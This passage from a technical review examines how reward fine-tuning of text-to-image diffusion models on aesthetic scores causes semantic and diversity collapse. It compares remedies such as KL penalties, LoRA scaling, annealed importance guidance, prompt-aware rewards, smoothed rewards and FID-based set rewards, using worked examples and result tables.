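Reward fine-tuning improved every score except FID. The rise in GenEval, the object test, is good evidence against semantic collapse. The aesthetic score rose by only 0.32, less than in any baseline run that did damage, so the developers may have stayed well below the range where damage begins.

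FID is harder to interpret. It compares the overall statistics of a large set of generated pictures with those of real photographs, so it gets worse if the pictures become more polished than ordinary photographs or less varied. Chen and colleagues attribute the change to narrower or more specialised training data and consider FID less reliable after fine-tuning. They may well be right, but PickScore, GenEval and the aesthetic score all judge one picture at a time, so FID is the only reported metric that could have revealed a loss of variety. Measuring the distance between pictures generated from the same prompt would have shown whether variety had fallen.

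Krea 2 is a more relevant example, because its developers fine-tuned it mainly on an aesthetic reward before release. It shows that such training can be part of making a usable model, though we can't tell from it how many attempts failed first.

Single-image collapse must be extremely rare in released models, because anyone who typed two different prompts would see it. Milder faults could be much easier to miss. For example, a tester who never asks for a cartoon won't notice the push towards photorealism that Ban and colleagues found.

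To measure such faults in a released model, one would need the version from just before reward fine-tuning, and could then compare the variety and content of the pictures both versions make from the same prompts. Without the earlier version, it is hard to tell which stage of training led a model to produce ten similar pink cakes when asked for ten birthday cakes. In DiT-Air, FID worsened by almost as much during supervised fine-tuning (9.5 points) as during reward fine-tuning (9.7).

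## What prevents or delays the collapse

Developers who fine-tune on an aesthetic score can limit the collapse by optimising less, keeping the fine-tuned model close to the base model, changing the reward, or scoring whole sets of pictures instead of single ones. Most of these remedies lower the reward the model achieves. Researchers have mostly tested them on prompt-aware rewards, so their effect under an aesthetic score is partly inferred.

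### Optimising less

A developer can stop early by saving the model at intervals during training, scoring pictures from each saved version with a held-out reward that takes the prompt as input, and keeping the version that scores best. This takes only one training run, but it gives up whatever the later steps would have added to the training reward. *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* (Liang, Zhang and Yang, 2026) proposes another remedy but still recommends stopping early, because shortcuts could take over even with that remedy if training went on long enough.

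A developer can also leave the weights alone, generate n pictures for each request and deliver the one with the highest score. This strictly limits how often the requested content is lost. If the base model produces a portrait for "a bicycle" once in 10,000 pictures, at most 0.5% of batches of 50 contain a portrait, so at most 0.5% of users can receive one, however high it scores. In the MIRA experiments, choosing the best of 50 added only about 0.7 points to the aesthetic score. Fine-tuning can raise the score much more, without needing 50 times the computation for every picture.

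### A penalty for leaving the base model

Under a KL penalty, the optimal model multiplies the base model's odds between two pictures by an amount that depends on their scores and on β. Deng, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *PRDP*, built a training method (proximal reward difference prediction) around this relation. For two pictures x and y with the same prompt,

log[ p(x) / p_base(x) ] − log[ p(y) / p_base(y) ] = ( r(x) − r(y) ) / β

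Here p(x) and p_base(x) are the probabilities that the fine-tuned model and the base model take the denoising steps that led to x. One round of training works like this:

1. The current model generates 16 pictures for each of 32 prompts, and the program stores the denoising steps.
2. The reward model scores the pictures.
3. For every pair of pictures with the same prompt, the program computes both sides of the equation.
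4. It adjusts the weights to shrink the squared difference between the two sides, with a cap on how far the probabilities can move in one round.

Plain policy-gradient training keeps making a picture more likely for as long as it scores above average. PRDP stops raising the probability of the higher-scoring picture relative to the other once the model favours it by the required amount, and lowers it if the model goes further.

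Deng and colleagues tested the penalty on the LAION aesthetic score with Stable Diffusion 1.4, using the names of the 45 animals as prompts. Each run used 128,000 pictures, more than twice as many as the corrected DDPO run. DDPO, which had no penalty, ignored the prompts completely and drew similar pictures for all of them. This is clearer evidence of single-image collapse under DDPO than its developers published. PRDP with β = 0.1 failed in the same way and reached an even higher score. With β = 10 it still drew the right animals and scored well above the base model. The held-out rewards, HPSv2 and PickScore, rose as β increased.

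A β of 10 in the published code corresponds to at most 0.2 in the formula, because the code averages the log-ratios over the 50 denoising steps, whereas the formula adds them up. At 0.2, a one-point advantage in score multiplies the odds by about 150, so the style can still change a lot.

In similar but shorter runs on HPSv2 and PickScore, the same group used a β of only 0.00003, and the pictures still showed the animals. Those two scores vary over a much smaller range than the aesthetic score, but even relative to the gains in score, the penalty was thousands of times weaker. It seems that the pictures kept matching their prompts mainly because these rewards take the prompt into account, whereas with the aesthetic score the penalty had to keep them matched.

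The same paper describes another collapse that is easy to confuse with reward hacking. When Deng and colleagues trained DDPO on HPSv2 with more than 100,000 prompts, it produced irrelevant pictures or noise, and its average HPSv2 score on the training prompts was 0.246, below the base model's 0.269. A model that exploits a reward should score higher on it, so this was unstable training. DDPO normally compares each picture with the average for its prompt, but each prompt came up only about five times, too few for a reliable average. Switching off this comparison made DDPO unstable even with 45 prompts. PRDP reached 0.318 on the large set, but it also turned pictures into noise without its cap on updates. When a model starts producing noise, a useful first check is therefore whether the training reward rose or fell.

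### Does a KL penalty only buy time?

Liang and colleagues are much less optimistic about KL penalties. They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 3.5 Medium on several prompt-aware rewards and found that a penalty slowed the rise in reward. At similar rewards, runs with and without a penalty produced images with much the same faults. They conclude that the penalty mainly delays hacking. They report no scores or penalty weights for this comparison.

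This doesn't contradict the PRDP result, because Deng and colleagues compared runs of equal length, while Liang and colleagues compared runs at equal reward. The model trained with β = 10 may have kept the animals in its images simply because its aesthetic score had risen less. Comparing it with an early checkpoint of the β = 0.1 model that had the same score would test this.

In theory, a penalty should limit the reward a model reaches as well as slow training. For a fixed β, the penalised optimum has a definite average reward, and a run that reaches it should level off. A strong penalty can keep the reward below the level at which content disappears. If the penalty is weak, the reward may level off only far above that point, in which case the penalty just delays the collapse in a run of ordinary length.

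The penalty can also matter at equal reward. Suppose that for the prompt "a bicycle" the base model draws a photo of a bicycle 90% of the time (score 5), a painted bicycle almost 10% of the time (score 6) and an unrelated portrait 0.01% of the time (score 7).

| Fine-tuned model | Average reward | KL divergence from the base model |
|---|---|---|
| Always a painted bicycle | 6 | 2.3 |
| Half bicycle photos, half portraits | 6 | 4.0 |

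These models earn the same reward, but any KL penalty favours the painted bicycles. An unpenalised run might still reach the painted bicycles first, because the base model draws them far more often than the portrait. The runs with and without the penalty would then look alike at a score of 6, as Liang and colleagues describe, and differ only later.

How well a penalty works also depends on the type of fault. Liang and colleagues saw bare backgrounds, repeated layouts, and recurring colours and styles. The base model probably produces many such pictures already, so a penalty does little to discourage them. It produces a portrait for the prompt "a bicycle" far less often, so the penalty for doing so is much larger. A penalty is therefore likely to preserve the subject of a picture better than its style or background.

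The Flow-GRPO experiments are harder to reconcile with the claim about timing. In runs using Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and GenEval, accuracy was the same with and without a penalty, but held-out quality was much lower without it.

Staying close to the base model may have given Liang and colleagues little protection because they switched off guidance, which normally exaggerates the prompt's influence during sampling. Without it, their base model drew poor pictures, scoring only 0.20 on GenEval, compared with 0.63 in the Flow-GRPO experiments.

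The claim that a penalty mainly delays the collapse seems too general, though a penalty doesn't correct what the reward favours. It can also fail outright, as in the penalised DDPO runs of Kang and colleagues, which lost nearly all of the requested content.

### Changing the strength after training

A developer has to choose the weight of a KL penalty before training, and a weight that works for one model can fail for another. Jena and colleagues tried eight weights between 0.1 and 50, and each run took 32 GPU-hours. Stable Diffusion XL produced good pictures at a weight of 10, but the smaller Stable Diffusion 1.4 broke down at that weight and did best at 0.1.

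LoRA scaling avoids these repeated runs. After training, the developer multiplies the LoRA correction BA by a number α between 0 and 1, so the weights become W₀ + αBA.

Clark and colleagues compared LoRA scaling with early stopping and a KL penalty. They trained models on HPSv2 and checked them with PickScore, and LoRA scaling gave the best combination of the two scores. They applied the KL penalty only to the last denoising step, when most of the composition is already settled, which put it at a disadvantage. PickScore is also a weak check, since both scorers are fine-tuned versions of the same CLIP model, and it can't detect a loss of variety.

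Jena and colleagues explain LoRA scaling as a hidden penalty on the weights. Suppose the training loss is shaped like a bowl with its lowest point at the fine-tuned weights. Adding k times a bowl of the same shape, centred on the base weights, moves the lowest point to

W₀ + BA / (1 + k)

Scaling by 0.75 is therefore equivalent to training with a penalty of k = 1/3. But this assumes that training has reached a minimum and that the bowl shape extends back to the base model. An aesthetic run that stops while its score is still climbing doesn't meet the first condition, so we can't conclude from this argument that lost content will return as α falls.

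Both LoRA scaling and a KL penalty apply equally to all denoising steps. Jena and colleagues consider this wasteful, because early steps settle which of many possible pictures will appear and later steps mostly add detail. Their alternative, annealed importance guidance, uses both models to make each picture:

1. The sampler starts from random noise as usual.
2. At each step, the base model and the fine-tuned model both make a prediction from the current array.
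3. The sampler combines them as γ · (base prediction) + (1 − γ) · (fine-tuned prediction).
4. The weight γ falls from 1 at the first step to 0 at the last, so the base model chooses the composition and the fine-tuned model finishes it.

With PickScore and HPSv2 as rewards, combining the fine-tuned model with the base model gave a better trade-off between reward and variety than a KL penalty or LoRA scaling. LoRA scaling came close on FID but covered less of the base model's range, especially with Stable Diffusion XL. In a study with 36 participants and more than 1,500 votes, participants judged the combined models' images more varied and of higher quality than those from the fine-tuned models alone. The study didn't include LoRA scaling or a KL penalty, so the comparison with those methods relies on automatic measures.

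The method should suit an aesthetic reward, because the base model would determine the image's subject before the fine-tuned model took over. Clark and colleagues used fine-tuned weights for only the last part of a 50-step run, and the images changed substantially only when that part lasted at least 10 to 20 steps. Switching late would therefore keep the subject but lose much of the style learned in training. Running two models at each step also roughly doubles the computation.

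### Adding rewards that read the prompt

For their main showcase model, Clark and colleagues trained on a weighted sum:

r = 10 · PickScore + 2 · HPSv2 + 0.05 · aesthetic score

They chose the weights by trying a few settings and looking at sample pictures. The weights range widely partly because the three gradients differ greatly in size.

A gain of two aesthetic points adds only 0.1 to this sum, which a loss of 0.01 in PickScore cancels. When Deng and colleagues trained DDPO on PickScore with the large prompt set, the failed model's PickScore on photo prompts was 0.039 below the base model's. A drop that large would cancel a gain of nearly eight aesthetic points. Some of the drop came from poor quality, but under these weights an attractive portrait would still be unlikely to replace a bicycle.

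The combined reward improved content in some cases. For "a raccoon washing dishes", the fine-tuned model almost always drew what the prompt described, compared with less than half the time for the base model. But the fine-tuned model also added detail when the prompt asked for a simple drawing. Clark and colleagues scaled the LoRA weights by 0.75 to reduce overfitting in a published set of uncurated samples, so they evidently didn't consider the combined reward sufficient.

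The size of the aesthetic gain depends on the balance between the terms. The CLIP constraint in *TextCraftor* prevented the collapse but left only a small gain.

Liang and colleagues measured this downside for three prompt-aware rewards. Their method trains a second network, the critic, to estimate the final reward from a half-finished picture, with a separate output for each reward. The results below are for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium.

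| Training | CLIP | HPSv2.1 | GenEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.228 | 0.175 | 0.201 |
| On that reward alone | 0.303 | 0.364 | 0.976 |
| On all three rewards | 0.277 | 0.313 | 0.924 |

Joint training kept 66% of the possible gain in CLIP, 73% in HPSv2.1 and 93% in GenEval. Training on GenEval alone often produced the right objects without a background, and adding HPSv2.1 brought back fuller scenes. Liang and colleagues say joint training delayed hacking and made it milder but did not eliminate it.

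Some of the delay may come from weaker optimisation. All runs lasted 300 rounds. In joint training, the program drew prompts equally from three collections, each labelled with its own reward. If it scored each picture only on the reward for its prompt, each reward applied to a third as many pictures as in a separate run. A longer joint run would show how much of the benefit remains.

### Smoothing the reward

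A second scorer may not notice an adversarial pattern, especially if it is built on the same network as the first. Kim and Sim instead make training ignore scores that depend on tiny details. They replace r(x) with the lowest score in a small neighbourhood of x. Suppose one picture scores 7 but a tiny change can lower that to 5.5, while another scores 6.5 and never falls below 6.4. The smoothed reward prefers the second picture. Each training step goes as follows:

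1. The model generates a picture, and the program finds the pixel changes that would raise the score fastest.
2. It shifts the picture a short distance in the opposite direction.
3. It also shifts the image model's weights slightly in the direction that lowers the score fastest.
4. It computes the reward gradient with both shifts in place and uses it to update the original weights.

Kim and Sim added these steps to existing methods that train on HPSv2. The table shows results for Stable Diffusion 1.5 on DrawBench, a set of test prompts.

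| Method | HPSv2.1 | PickScore | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 24.02 | 21.02 | −0.147 |
| DRaFT-LV | 25.59 | 20.96 | −0.062 |
| DRaFT-LV, smoothed | 26.67 | 21.12 | 0.035 |
| AlignProp | 25.12 | 20.98 | −0.033 |
| AlignProp, smoothed | 29.59 | 21.51 | 0.268 |

The held-out scores rose, but so did HPSv2.1, which is close to the training reward. If adversarial patterns had accounted for much of the original score, removing them should have lowered it. The extra steps may simply have made training more effective, and the held-out scores could have risen too because all three scorers favour similar images. Either way, the method did not lower the reward in these tests, although it needs extra gradient calculations at every step.

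Smoothing an aesthetic score wouldn't make it depend on the prompt. If r(x) is the same for every prompt, so is the lowest score near x, and one image still gets the highest smoothed score for all of them.

### Why dropout changed nothing

If the aesthetic predictor's head is purely linear, a short calculation shows why dropout failed even at the 95% rate that Clark and colleagues tried. Dropout multiplies each number eᵢ in the embedding by a random factor mᵢ, which is 0 with probability q and 1/(1 − q) otherwise. The average of mᵢ is

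q · 0 + (1 − q) · 1/(1 − q) = 1

The average score is therefore a·e + b, the same as without dropout. In the earlier example with a = (3, 4), e = (0.6, 0.8) and b = 1, the score was 6. At a dropout rate of 50%, four outcomes are equally likely.

| Numbers kept | Score |
|---|---|
| Both | 11 |
| Only the first | 4.6 |
| Only the second | 7.4 |
| Neither | 1 |

Their average is again 6. The same holds for a stack of linear layers with independent dropout in each, because each layer preserves the average. At 95% dropout, the kept numbers grow twentyfold and single scores become very noisy, but the average gradient still points in the same direction.

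The DRaFT experiments probably used a linear head. Clark and colleagues call it only a "feedforward neural network" on top of CLIP, which usually implies non-linear steps. But LAION's released code has no such steps, and its weights would probably give poor scores if someone added them.

### Scoring sets of pictures

Clark and colleagues tried a diversity bonus that scored pictures in pairs. To save computation, they compared each picture in a batch only with the one in the mirrored position (the first with the last, and so on). With four pictures per batch, as in their other small runs, this gives two comparisons instead of six.

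The bonus also compared pairs of pictures regardless of their prompts. With 45 animal names, two random pictures share a prompt only about 2% of the time, so the bonus mostly rewarded differences between pictures for different prompts. A sunset for "wolf" and a castle for "duck" would have earned it just as well as a wolf and a duck. Very different styles would also have earned it, which may explain why the researchers got overly stylised pictures.

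Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Visual Generative Models via Distribution-wise Rewards*, give the model a set of real pictures to match. Their reward is the negative of FID, computed on the features of an image-recognition network. With a single feature, FID reduces to

FID = (difference in means)² + (difference in standard deviations)²

Suppose real pictures have a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 2. A model that always produces the same picture, with a value of 5, has an FID of 0 + 2² = 4. A varied model with a mean of 5.5 and the right spread has an FID of 0.25. Repetition therefore worsens the FID even if the repeated picture is typical.

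FID normally needs about 50,000 pictures and gives one number for all of them, which is too expensive and too vague for training. Li and colleagues solved this by replacing a few pictures at a time:

1. The model generates a reference set of 5,000 pictures, balanced across subjects.
2. The program removes 50 of them at random, and the model generates 50 new ones of the same subjects.
3. The program computes the FID of the altered set against 5,000 real pictures, and its negative is the reward for all 50 new pictures.
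4. After many such replacements, training makes the best quarter of the new pictures more likely.
5. Every ten steps, the current model generates a fresh reference set.

SiT is an image model that takes a subject label from ImageNet instead of a written prompt. Training it to reduce FID, a distance between sets of generated and real images, improved FID from 8.30 to 5.77. Training the same model on ImageReward, which scores one picture at a time, worsened FID to 34.26, made the pictures less varied and produced strange rainbow patterns. A model trained on FID can be expected to do well on FID, so the same distance computed with DINOv2, a different network, is better evidence. That distance improved from 230 to 165 for the model trained on FID.

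The improvement appeared when the sampler added fresh noise at each step, as in training, but FID stagnated with the faster noise-free sampler that people normally use. To avoid this problem, Li and colleagues also used the reward to choose how to average saved versions of another model. That worked with the noise-free sampler, but FID improved only from 3.74 to 3.52.

An FID-based reward would rule out drawing one picture for every prompt, but it wouldn't fully restore the link between pictures and prompts. FID compares the whole generated set with the whole real set, so a model that drew cats for "dog" and dogs for "cat" would get the same reward as a faithful one. Aesthetic rewards have the same shuffling problem. The reward would at least not favour breaking a link that the base model already has. One could reward the link itself by computing the distance separately for each subject or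 by comparing pictures together with their prompts.

The method also no longer aims to raise an aesthetic score. It aims to match the look of the chosen real pictures, so a developer who wanted attractive results would have to collect a large and varied set of attractive pictures.

### Matching remedies to failures

The entries below apply to training on an aesthetic score. Only the KL penalty and prompt-aware terms have direct evidence of protecting content in that setting. The other entries are partly inferred from how the methods work.

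| Remedy | Semantic collapse | Diversity collapse | Adversarial patterns | Reward given up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early stopping | Delays it | Delays it | Delays them | All later gains |
| KL penalty | Prevents it if strong enough | Reduces it | Unclear | More as β rises |
| LoRA scaling | Reduces it | Reduces it | Weakens them | More as α falls |
| Annealed importance guidance | Should reduce it | Reduces it | Little effect, since the fine-tuned model adds the final detail | More with a later handover |
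| Prompt-aware terms | Prevent it if their weight is high enough | No direct effect | Help only if the scorers have different weaknesses | Much of the aesthetic gain in *TextCraftor* |
| Smoothed reward | No effect | No effect | Should reduce them | None in tests on HPSv2 |
| Rewards for sets | Prevent one picture for all prompts, but not mismatches | Reduce it | Unclear | The aesthetic score is no longer the goal |

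A developer could combine several of these remedies, using a prompt-aware term and a smoothed reward during training, and annealed importance guidance could then restore variety when the model generates images. The gains might not add up, since each remedy also reduces how far the model moves towards the reward. None of these papers tests that combination on an aesthetic score.
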